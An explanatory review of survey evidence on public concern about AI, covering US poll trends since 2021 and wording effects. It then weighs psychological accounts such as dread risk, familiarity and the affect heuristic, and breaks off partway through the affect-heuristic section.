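# Which psychological accounts explain public concern about AI risk

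## How concern about AI has changed and what an explanation must cover

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) is the worry people report when pollsters ask how they feel about the technology or what they expect it to do. In the United States, about half of adults now say they are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Psychologists who study how people judge hazards have several explanations for this. Political scientists have another, which is that people's concern depends on whom they listen to. People may also be concerned because they expect AI to do harm and can say why. These explanations lead to different predictions, so survey data can count against some of them.

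Concern here means a person's answer to a survey question. Someone who says AI concerns them may worry about it often, or may never have thought about it before the survey. Concern also differs from perceived risk, which is how harmful a person judges AI to be, and from perceived benefit, which is how useful they judge it to be. Many people rate a technology high on both risk and benefit.

### One jump, then a plateau

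The clearest series of US surveys comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization that has asked national samples nearly the same question six times. Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Pew Research Center (2026) lists the dates of all six rounds, and Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) has the results by age. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

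| Fieldwork | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 1–7, 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| Dec 12–18, 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| Jul 31–Aug 6, 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| Aug 12–18, 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| Jun 9–15, 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| Jun 22–28, 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

The national figure rose by 14 percentage points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. It had risen by one point in the year before, and in the three years since it has stayed between 50% and 52%. The 2026 survey of 3,488 adults has a margin of error of 1.8 points. The margin on a difference between two surveys of that size is about 2.5 points, so the small dip and recovery after 2023 could be chance. The increase in concern since 2021 had already happened by August 2023, so an explanation must account for a sudden rise rather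 than a steady climb.

A change in the survey doesn't seem to explain the jump, because neither of the two changes Pew made came between December 2022 and August 2023. Pew changed the question once, dropping the short definition and the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" that it had used in 2021. It had made that change by December 2022, and the result moved by one point. Pew also ran these surveys entirely online until June 2024 and has since added some telephone interviews.

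The obvious candidate is ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced a mass public to fluent machine writing when OpenAI released it on November 30, 2022. Pew's next round began twelve days later and found 38% more concerned than excited, almost the same as in 2021, so the chatbot's arrival had not alarmed people within its first two weeks. The change came during the following seven months, as use and news coverage spread. But those months also brought GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, and open letters in which AI researchers and executives warned of the dangers, and the influences cannot be separated using two surveys so far apart. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the fifth edition of a yearly international survey, reports similar timing, with a sudden shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which Ipsos attributes to ChatGPT, and little change since.

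Most of the newly concerned seem to have previously felt equally concerned and excited about AI. Between the two rounds, the share of Americans who felt this way fell from 46% to 36%, and the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 15% to 10%. These are net figures, and individuals will have moved in every direction, but they suggest that the typical newly concerned person already had some worries about AI and lost the enthusiasm that had balanced them.

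The jump occurred in every age group: 13 points among adults under 30, 14 among those aged 30 to 49, and 16 in each of the two older groups. The groups then diverged. Concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, with a dip to 39% in between. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell in every round, from 59% to 47%. The other two groups ended close to where they had been. Pew's national figure therefore stayed flat partly because the rise among adults under 30 offset the fall among those aged 50 to 64.

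Some of this change comes from turnover, because over three years about a quarter of the 18-to-29 group ages out and teenagers replace them. But for turnover alone to raise the group's concern by 13 points, concern would have to be about 52 points higher among the newcomers than among those who left, which is hard to believe. Most of the change must have happened among people who were in the group throughout.

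The plateau in Pew's figure could also hide stronger concern, because someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is frightened today gives Pew the same answer both times. Polls that ask about harm show more movement. Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. Its *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) puts the "more harm" share at 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, a period when Pew's figure barely changed. Quinnipiac University, which polls by telephone, asks whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) shows "more harm" rising from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. A good part of that rise may therefore come from people forming a view for the first time.

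So the plateau is in the balance between concern and excitement. Expected harm rose between 2025 and 2026 in both polls that asked about it. Gallup and Pew agree on the trend among adults under 30. In Gallup's polls, the share of this group answering "more harm" rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

### Autumn 2026, at home and abroad

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Another 27% thought the pace was "about right", according to the Associated Press article in Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

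Two days after that fieldwork ended, Quinnipiac released a poll with a more drastic question: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, 73% in all. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good, little changed from 55% and 34% in March. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is fair if a risk is any chance above zero, but the question does not distinguish people who think the threat is very unlikely from people who expect the worst. A person who puts the chance at one in a thousand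 may reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen.

It is unclear whether concern grew over the summer of 2026. YouGov, which polls people who have signed up to its panel, titled its September results *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Quinnipiac's question about harm shows no such rise, and Pew's latest round dates from June, too early to show a change over the summer.

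Americans are more worried about AI than people in most countries. Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026. Across those countries, a median of 37% were more concerned than excited about AI, and a median of 41% were equally concerned and excited (The News International, *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?*, 2026). According to Pew's report, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), concern is especially widespread in high-income countries and has grown in some places.

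However, concern does not closely track national income. Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* reports that, in a 2025 survey of 25 countries, about half of adults were more concerned than excited in the United States, Italy, Australia, Greece and Brazil, a middle-income country. The share was much lower in India, at 19%, and in South Korea, a rich, high-tech country, at 16%, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). South Korea is hard for more than one theory to explain, since its people are about as likely as Americans to expect AI to lead to job losses.

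### How much the wording matters

In their review *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that poll results depend heavily on question framing, sampling method and interview dates. Four US polls from 2026, three of them already mentioned, illustrate the point. The fourth, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), measures views on a scale from very positive to very negative.

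| Poll | What people chose between | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | More concerned, more excited, or equally both | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | More harm, more good, or equal amounts | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Very or somewhat negative, equal, somewhat or very positive | 42% | 32% | 17% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | More harm or more good in day-to-day life | 55% | not offered | 34% |

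The negative answer outnumbers the positive one in every poll, and Roser, who compared these pollsters and one more, found the same in all five. The size of the lead varies. Gallup and Quinnipiac both ask about harm and good, and the main difference is that Gallup offers "equal amounts" as an answer and Quinnipiac does not. Without that middle answer, the harm share is 16 points higher and the good share is 25 points higher, so pessimists outnumber optimists by about three to two instead of more than four to one. If the two samples are comparable, people who would choose the middle answer lean slightly toward good when it isn't offered, and much the same public can look more or less pessimistic depending on whether a poll includes it.

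The level of concern a survey finds also depends on whether people must choose between concern and excitement or can report both. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked about them separately in March 2026, 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). These shares total 115%, so at least 15% were both. This is why 80% of Americans can be concerned about AI while about half are more concerned than excited.

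Adding a "not sure" option, by contrast, sometimes makes little difference. Pew offered one when it asked about the pace of AI in February 2026, and 16% chose it. Yet Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) shows that 63% answered "too quickly", almost exactly the AP-NORC figure. Fewer people chose the other answers in Pew's survey, where 19% thought the pace about right and 2% too slow, compared with 27% and 8% in AP-NORC's. The view that AI is moving too fast therefore looks fairly firm.

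People can be concerned about AI without ranking it among their top concerns. The research firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including the United States, about their top concerns for the next five years. *AI becomes a top global concern*, by Zhang and Johnson, reports that just over a third included AI development. That put AI ahead of immigration and energy security, but the share is much smaller than polls that ask only about AI would suggest.

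International results can reverse depending on the wording of the question or the choice of countries. Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, and "more excited than concerned" was not the most common answer in any of them. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) covers a September 2026 Gallup report on 37 countries, in 34 of which positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones. Gallup's own summary, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), adds that people in Western countries express high levels of worry. A theory of why people in general fear AI would first need evidence that the fear is general.

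### Four things to explain

"Why are people worried about AI?" runs together four questions, and an account may do well on one and badly on the next.

An explanation must cover why so many people are concerned about AI, and why concern outweighs excitement by so much in the United States. It must also cover why concern jumped in 2023 and then stayed flat nationally, while concern among young and middle-aged adults moved in opposite directions.

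Concern also varies by country and age, though the direction of the age gap depends on the question. In Pew's 2026 survey, people aged 65 and over were the most likely to be "more concerned than excited", at 59% against 55% of adults under 30. Annenberg found the reverse a few months earlier, with 53% of adults under 30 negative about AI and 32% of those 65 and over. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned. Evidence on whether familiarity calms people is mixed. Annenberg found that 34% of heavy users had a negative view of AI, against 46% of non-users, but Quinnipiac found that 50% of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, against 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. Democrats are more concerned than Republicans.

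Finally, people's views of AI depend on how it is used. In March 2026 Quinnipiac found that 64% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in education, while they split almost evenly on health care, 45% to 43%. They opposed letting the military use AI to select targets by 51% to 36%, and divided 45% to 44% on its use for security surveillance. Dreksler and colleagues found similar variation across the wider literature. If AI itself were what troubled people, their views on education and health care should differ less.

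If cautious people worry more about any new technology, temperament would help explain why some people are more concerned about AI than others. But a stable trait cannot by itself explain why Pew's figure rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, when Americans remained about as cautious as before. Temperament may still have contributed if ChatGPT gave cautious people a reason to worry, but it would then explain only who responded, while ChatGPT would explain the timing. Any account based on a permanent feature of the human mind likewise needs to include something that changed in 2023, and then something else that changed for young people but not for their parents.

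### What each kind of survey can establish

A one-off survey can measure how concerned people are and show which groups differ, but its accuracy depends first on the sample. Roser used only polls that recruit people at random. He excluded opt-in polls, which anyone can join, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%. Even with a perfect sample, a single survey can't show why groups differ. Heavy users of AI may be less negative because use reassures them or because people who dislike AI avoid it, and the survey results would look the same either way.

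A survey that repeatedly asks comparable samples the same question can show that opinion changed and roughly when, which rules out causes that came too late or never changed. It cannot show which of several events in the same months was responsible, and longer gaps between rounds leave more possible causes. The percentages also do not show who changed their minds, unless the pollster follows the same people from one round to the next. Dreksler and colleagues list the shortage of good tracking studies among the main gaps in research on opinion about AI, which is why conclusions depend so heavily on Pew's six readings.

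To test whether one thing causes another, researchers use survey experiments, which randomly assign people to different texts or questions. Suppose 1,000 people read an article about an AI accident, another 1,000 read about gardening, and 52% of the first group and 42% of the second then call themselves concerned. Random assignment made the groups alike in everything else, and luck alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points, so the article must have made a difference. Comparing Gallup with Quinnipiac gives weaker evidence about wording than an experiment would, because those polls also differ in their dates, their samples and the exact subject of the question. An experiment can prove that a mechanism exists, but it usually measures the effect of one text minutes after people read it. To judge whether that mechanism affected millions of Americans in the first half of 2023,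 researchers also need trend data.

Pollsters' choice of questions also limits the evidence. Dreksler and colleagues drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI and found that the vast majority were about what people know and believe, and few were about what they feel. As a result, there has been less data for testing theories that treat feelings as the main source of concern.

### The competing accounts

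Six accounts recur in research and commentary. More than one may be right, because they could explain different parts of the record of public concern.

Four of the accounts describe how people come to a judgment. Researchers in the psychometric paradigm ask people to rate many hazards on many qualities, then look for the few dimensions behind the ratings. They would trace concern about AI to dread risk, the sense that a hazard is catastrophic, frightening and hard to control, and to unknown risk, the sense that it is new and poorly understood. According to the affect heuristic, people have a quick feeling that AI is good or bad and use it to judge both the risks and the benefits. Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, with both measured from a reference point that is often the present state of things. It would leave people uneasy about a technology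 even if the potential gains and losses were equal. According to the elite-cue account, people who have little time to study AI base their views on the positions of politicians, parties, experts and other prominent figures.

The other two accounts are simpler and rely less on psychology. People may expect AI to cause particular harms, especially job losses, for reasons they can state. Or they may distrust the companies that build AI and the governments that are supposed to restrain them, and would worry less if others controlled the same systems.

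## Dread and unfamiliarity

Psychologists developed the psychometric paradigm in the 1970s to explain why people strongly fear some hazards that kill relatively few. Cars kill and injure many more people than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels less safe. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues proposed that people also respond to a hazard's qualities, such as whether it kills many at once, whether those exposed chose the risk, and how well anyone understands it. On this view, AI may worry people because it seems to have such qualities, even if they think it is unlikely to hurt them.

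### Nine ratings and two dimensions

In the 1978 study, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands rated 30 activities and technologies from 1 to 7 on nine qualities. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study almost unchanged with 75 Americans recruited online in August 2013. The table gives the average ratings for nuclear power and for bicycles, a familiar hazard.

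| What the scale measured (1 to 7) | Nuclear power | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 5.08 | 1.82 |
| Immediate to delayed | 4.39 | 3.14 |
| Known to unknown, for those exposed | 3.59 | 2.22 |
| Known to unknown, for science | 2.47 | 2.29 |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | 2.19 | 5.42 |
| New to old | 3.73 | 6.42 |
| Kills one at a time to kills many at once | 5.97 | 2.33 |
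| Common to dreaded | 5.28 | 1.61 |
| Certainly not fatal to certainly fatal | 5.71 | 3.42 |

Many of these ratings overlap. Hazards that people see as killing many at once also tend to get high ratings for fatality and dread, so one number can stand in for all three with little loss. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding such numbers. It starts from the correlations between the ratings and looks for a few underlying scores, called factors, that can approximately reproduce them. In the 2013 data, with all scores on a common scale, the rating for killing many at once works out as:

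rating ≈ 0.85 × dread score − 0.18 × unknown score

The multipliers, called loadings, show how closely each quality is associated with each factor. Two factors accounted for 84% of the variation in the nine ratings. Researchers name each factor themselves, choosing a label that fits the qualities with high loadings on it.

Later work, including Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), uses the labels dread risk and unknown risk for the two dimensions. Dread risk includes fatality, and unknown risk includes delayed effects. Lack of control was associated mainly with unknown risk in the 1978 data, but with dread risk in later studies.

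Bicycles score low on both dread and unknown risk, because riders choose them, know what can go wrong and seldom die in large numbers at once. In 1978 nuclear power scored extremely high on both. By 2013 it had dropped to tenth of the 30 hazards on unknown risk, but it remained extreme on dread. Participants who judged overall risk gave it 64, second only to handguns, compared with 50 for motor vehicles and 20 for bicycles, on a scale that started at 10 for the least risky item. The two samples were small and of different kinds, so the comparison over time is rough, but it suggests that people can become familiar with a technology over 35 years and still fear it.

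Dread and unfamiliarity predict perceived risk about equally strongly, but in opposite directions. Among the 30 hazards rated in 2013, those that scored higher on dread seemed riskier, while those that scored higher on unfamiliarity seemed less risky. The second pattern makes sense for handguns and smoking, whose dangers are well known. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that newer hazards seemed riskier when they held the other eight qualities constant. But estimates based on nine overlapping qualities and only 30 hazards are fragile, and in the 1978 data newness had almost no correlation with perceived risk.

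### Where AI falls

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) applied the same procedure to generative AI, which produces text and images, in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*. In April 2025 they asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate seven digital threats. The figures are averages on scales from 1 to 7.

| Digital threat | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown |
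|---|---|---|---|
| Online credential theft | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI was by far the least familiar item on the list and ranked fourth on dread, yet only internet browsing seemed less risky overall. Part of the reason is that four of the other six items are attacks, which don't benefit the victim, while generative AI is a tool that many of these workers presumably find useful.

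The differences between individual workers are more informative. Those who dreaded generative AI more also rated it as riskier. The correlation was 0.47, the highest for any of the seven threats. How unknown they found it was almost unrelated to how risky they rated it (−0.05). The questionnaire defined generative AI with examples such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and workers might have answered differently about more powerful future systems.

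A much larger set of ratings casts doubt on whether unknown risk is a separate dimension. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, on the same nine qualities, a dataset they call the Basel Risk Norms. Two dimensions again captured almost 80% of the variation, but nearly all of that came from one, which resembled dread. The second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. It also wasn't clearly about the unknown, since the dread-like dimension correlated at least as strongly with ratings of how new and how little known a risk is.

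Hussain and colleagues then used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, to test what the nine ratings leave out. Most of the embeddings came from patterns in very large collections of text, and one came from free associations, the words people think of when they see a cue word. The nine ratings predicted 81.8% of the variance in how risky people found the 1,004 items on average. Free associations alone predicted 74.9%, and the two together predicted 91.0%. The language measures picked up emotional associations that the ratings missed, along with differences in how common the words are. What comes to mind when people hear "artificial intelligence" may therefore affect how risky it seems, in ways that questions about control and fatality do not capture.

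Figures as high as 81.8% describe differences between hazards, because averaging the ratings removes differences between people. They help explain why the public finds one technology riskier than another. The ratings are less able to explain why one person worries about AI and another doesn't. Among the Italian workers, dread had a correlation of 0.47 with how risky they found generative AI, which means it accounted for about 22% of the variation.

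### Does using AI calm people?

Concern about AI has not fallen as more Americans have used it, though it should have if unfamiliarity feeds concern. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of the 5,119 adults it surveyed in February used AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. The share using ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44%. Pew changed the wording of both questions for 2026, but that is unlikely to explain such large rises. Meanwhile, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI stayed at about half. In the February survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one.

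The age pattern fits the unfamiliarity account even less well. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%). Yet 48% of those under 30 expected a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over, and the under-30s are the group whose concern has risen since 2023. Use could still be calming people if something else has been alarming them faster, but any such effect has not been strong enough to bring concern down.

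Comparing individuals gives the unfamiliarity account more support. In a June and July 2026 survey reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years. That compares with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users, who had used it many times or almost every day. Age is unlikely to explain the gap, because young adults use AI more than the oldest group and are also more negative.

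Heavy users were less likely than non-users to expect AI to have a negative impact on education (31% against 49%), but about as likely to expect one on jobs (57% against 58%) and personal privacy (69% against 68%). If using AI eased worry by making the technology less strange, heavy users should be less worried about all three. A simpler reading is that they have found AI helpful for learning but have seen nothing to suggest that their jobs or data are safer.

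The gap may also exist because people who dislike AI avoid it. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people in both of its 2026 surveys, but its tables group them by their current use each time, so a person who gave up AI in the spring counts as a non-user in the summer. Between the two surveys, non-users grew from 16% to 21% of the public, and the share of non-users who were negative rose from 46% to 54%, even though the public as a whole became no more negative. These changes would fit disgruntled users quitting, but they could also be chance, since the surveys included only 195 and 253 non-users.

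*The social anatomy of AI anxiety* (Uğur and Dursun, 2025), a survey of 1,151 adults by researchers in Türkiye, found that people who used AI were more anxious about it than people who did not, averaging 3.82 and 3.60 respectively on a five-point scale. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for age, gender, marital status and employment. Users' higher anxiety therefore seems to reflect these characteristics, and is not evidence that using AI had alarmed or reassured them. The researchers recruited participants through mailing lists, social media and public institutions, so the averages may not hold for the wider population. A smaller survey, *The impact of career adapt-abilities on AI anxiety among English majors*, likewise found no clear difference in anxiety between students with different habits of AI use.

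Defenders of the account can reasonably reply that using a chatbot makes people familiar with chatbots, while much of what worries them is what AI will become. Pew's results and the Italian data both fit this. In Pew's results, Americans were far more likely to say that chatbots helped their productivity than that they hurt it (30% to 5%), but still expected AI to be bad for society in the long run. In the Italian data, Carbone and colleagues identified a group, mostly IT workers, who felt they understood other digital threats well. Even this group rated generative AI at 4.07 on the unknown scale, while no other threat scored above 2.93.

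But the reply makes the account much harder to test. If the unfamiliar thing is the future of AI, it is unfamiliar to everyone, so unfamiliarity can no longer explain why some people are more concerned than others. Researchers could ask people how well they understand where AI is heading and check whether the least informed worry most. The limited evidence points the other way, since Quinnipiac found more concern among Americans who felt they knew a great deal about AI. Learning about the subject can also be alarming. At a Harvard talk on whether AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity, the audience's median estimate of the probability rose from 50% to 70%, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who had known least about the subject moved most. An audience with a starting median of 50% is hardly typical, but its reaction suggests that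 unfamiliarity may leave people open to persuasion without making them worried beforehand.

Unfamiliarity may matter only for some people. The psychiatric review *Artificial intelligence anxiety* links high anxiety among people over 60 to inexperience with the technology. Among young people who use AI often, it links anxiety to jobs and careers. Growing familiarity might help explain why concern has fallen among Americans aged 50 to 64 as chatbots have spread, but Pew has found no lasting fall among those aged 65 and over.

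### Explanation or restatement

Researchers found the two dimensions by comparing many hazards, and opinions about a single hazard need not follow the same pattern. Nuclear power seems both more catastrophic and less controllable than cycling, but an engineer might believe that an AI failure would be catastrophic and that good design can prevent it.

*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) tested the pattern separately on COVID-19, the COVID-19 vaccines, the 2020s mpox outbreak and the mpox vaccines, applying factor analysis to the nine qualities in surveys of the US public. Catastrophe, dread and fatality always went together, and so did being unknown to the public and unknown to scientists. Lack of control and involuntary exposure, however, formed a separate third dimension for two of the four subjects. The two-dimensional pattern held up better for digital threats, where Carbone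 and colleagues found an acceptable fit. Still, an explanation of concern about AI that combines dread with a feeling of lost control needs evidence that the two go together for AI.

Explaining concern about AI by dread may also be circular. One of the nine scales asks whether people can think about a hazard reasonably calmly or have "great dread" of it as a gut reaction. A person who says they dread AI has come close to saying that AI concerns them, so a correlation between the two answers may show only that people answer consistently, and it doesn't explain where the feeling came from.

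The psychometric account is better supported when it explains dread by the other qualities. Across the 30 hazards in 2013, dread was higher for those that seemed more fatal (a correlation of 0.75), more likely to kill many at once (0.68) and less controllable (−0.70). These are beliefs about the hazard, so they can be right or wrong, unlike a feeling of dread. Someone who thinks that advanced AI could kill large numbers of people, and that nobody could stop it, has a reason to be frightened. Here the psychometric account overlaps with the simpler account that people expect harm for reasons they can give. Its distinctive claim is that some kinds of harm frighten people more than their likelihood would justify.

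Even that claim covers only part of the concern in the polls. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about 13 areas in 2026, respondents most often expected negative effects on personal privacy (69%), ahead of children's safety online and jobs. The list included no catastrophe of the kind that puts nuclear power at the far end of the dread scale, so the survey cannot show how concern about one would have compared. But a person could expect every harm near the top of the list without feeling dread in the psychometric sense.

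### What the account predicts for communicators

If dread drives concern, showing people who controls an AI system should calm them more than telling them that disaster is improbable. A one-in-a-thousand catastrophe is still frightening because its victims did not choose it and cannot stop it. Explaining who monitors a system, what would make them shut it down and who can overrule them directly addresses the fear that a catastrophe could not be stopped.

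The prediction goes further than the evidence. Fox-Glassman and Weber's scale measured whether a person could avoid death or serious injury by their own "personal skill or diligence". A cyclist has that kind of control over a bicycle, but no member of the public has it over a large AI model. People may not be comforted to learn that a company or a regulator has control, especially one they distrust. When Fox-Glassman and Weber held the other qualities constant, more controllable hazards even seemed riskier, though that estimate is as fragile as the one for newness. A direct test would randomly assign people to read either a low estimate of the chance of disaster or an account of who can shut the system down. If the prediction is right, the second group should be less concerned afterwards.

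## Judging risk by feeling

The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how risky AI is by their feelings (affect) about it, because that is easier than working out the risk. A person can dislike AI without any view on how many people it might kill or who could stop it.

### One feeling, two judgments

In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) describe how people judge a technology by feeling. Its name calls up images that experience has linked to good or bad feelings. These feelings add up to an overall impression, which comes to mind faster than a list of pros and cons. People use this impression to judge both benefit and risk, so a technology they feel good about seems useful and safe, while one they feel bad about seems useless and dangerous.

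Perceived risk and perceived benefit should therefore move in opposite directions. Real risks and benefits probably don't. Finucane and colleagues argue that they tend to rise together, because societies ban most things that are dangerous and of little use. Likewise, a more capable AI system could do more good and more harm. Yet people tend to see cigarettes and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines and X-rays as the opposite. Researchers measure this pattern with a correlation, which would be −1 if the two judgments moved in exactly opposite directions and 0 if they were unrelated.

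A negative correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit doesn't prove that people judge risk by feeling. Someone asked how risky X-rays are might subtract their medical value from the danger of the radiation and report the difference, which would also make useful things look safer. Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether feeling was the better explanation.

### Two experiments

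In the first study, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies. A randomly chosen half had 5.2 seconds to answer each item, and the others had no time limit. Time pressure should weaken the link between perceived risk and perceived benefit if the link depends on subtraction, which takes time, but strengthen it if people consult a feeling, which is quick. The table gives the correlation between the two ratings, calculated in three ways.

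| What the researchers correlated | Hurried | Unhurried |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratings of the items, without cigarettes and solar power | −0.69 | −0.62 |
| Each student's own ratings of those items (average student) | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| Different students' ratings of the same item (average item) | −0.37 | −0.12 |

The inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit was stronger under time pressure on every measure. The last row is the most relevant to why one person worries more than another. Among unhurried students, those who thought alcohol riskier did not think it less beneficial (a correlation of 0.07), but among hurried students the correlation was −0.71. For nuclear power, the correlation was −0.07 among unhurried students and −0.30 among hurried ones. But the groups were small, and the differences in the first two rows could be chance. The time limit also shortened each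 rating by only about a second, and it may have made students careless as well as more reliant on feeling.

The second experiment is the stronger test because the researchers gave people information about either risk or benefit and measured whether their judgment of the other changed. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each student was randomly assigned one of four kinds of text, describing high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit. The high-benefit text on nuclear power, for example, covered fuel imports and growing demand for electricity, and left out accidents and waste. Readers who judged risk separately from benefit would have had no reason to change their view of the risk.

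Many students who read only about a technology's risks or only about its benefits also changed their judgment of the other. After students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, its average perceived risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and its perceived benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, though the text didn't mention benefits. Across the 12 combinations of text and technology, changes in perceived risk and perceived benefit had a correlation of −0.75. Individual students were less consistent. The texts shifted the judgment they addressed in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other judgment moved in the opposite direction, as predicted, in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved in the same direction in 23%.

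*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the original texts. The table shows how much each text changed the judgment it did not mention.

| Text described | Unmentioned judgment | Predicted change | Average change (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
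| Low risk | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held. Readers of the low-benefit texts came to see the technologies as less useful, but not as riskier. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of a small benefit may be too dull to change how people feel.

The replication is strong evidence that information about risk changes how people judge benefits, and that good news about benefits lowers perceived risk. It is less certain that feeling causes the effect, since neither team measured how people felt about the three technologies. People would give much the same answers if they were subtracting risks from benefits, because a reader who learns that nuclear power is safer has less to subtract. Efendic and colleagues add that people may simply take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. The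 time-pressure experiment is better evidence against subtraction, although it is the smaller and weaker of the two.

### Seventy-one futures for AI

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in opinion about AI. They surveyed 1,100 people from an online panel chosen to resemble the German population. Each person rated 15 scenarios, drawn at random from 71 short statements about what AI will do within ten years. Respondents used separate six-point scales to judge how likely each scenario was, how risky for themselves, how useful, how harmful to society, and how positive or negative overall, which the researchers called value. The researchers converted the averages to a scale from −100 to +100, and the table gives six examples.

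| In ten years, AI ... | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 67.7 | 68.4 | −27.0 | −66.1 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | 42.3 | −29.4 | −43.4 |
| destroys many jobs | 45.7 | 48.7 | −13.6 | −33.5 |
| makes art that sells for real money | 14.8 | −11.2 | −37.6 | −16.0 |
| independently drives automobiles | 68.9 | 36.1 | 22.3 | 3.6 |
| improves our health | 19.7 | 5.2 | 31.1 | 23.8 |

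Across all 71 scenarios, people's average ratings were 34.7 for risk, −5.2 for benefit and −19.7 for value. Only 16 scenarios had a positive value rating. Scenarios that seemed riskier also tended to seem less useful, with a correlation of −0.52. Art and self-driving cars were exceptions. People thought art was fairly safe but of little use, and that self-driving cars were risky but useful.

Together, perceived risk and perceived benefit predicted value almost perfectly:

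value ≈ −0.504 × risk + 0.710 × benefit

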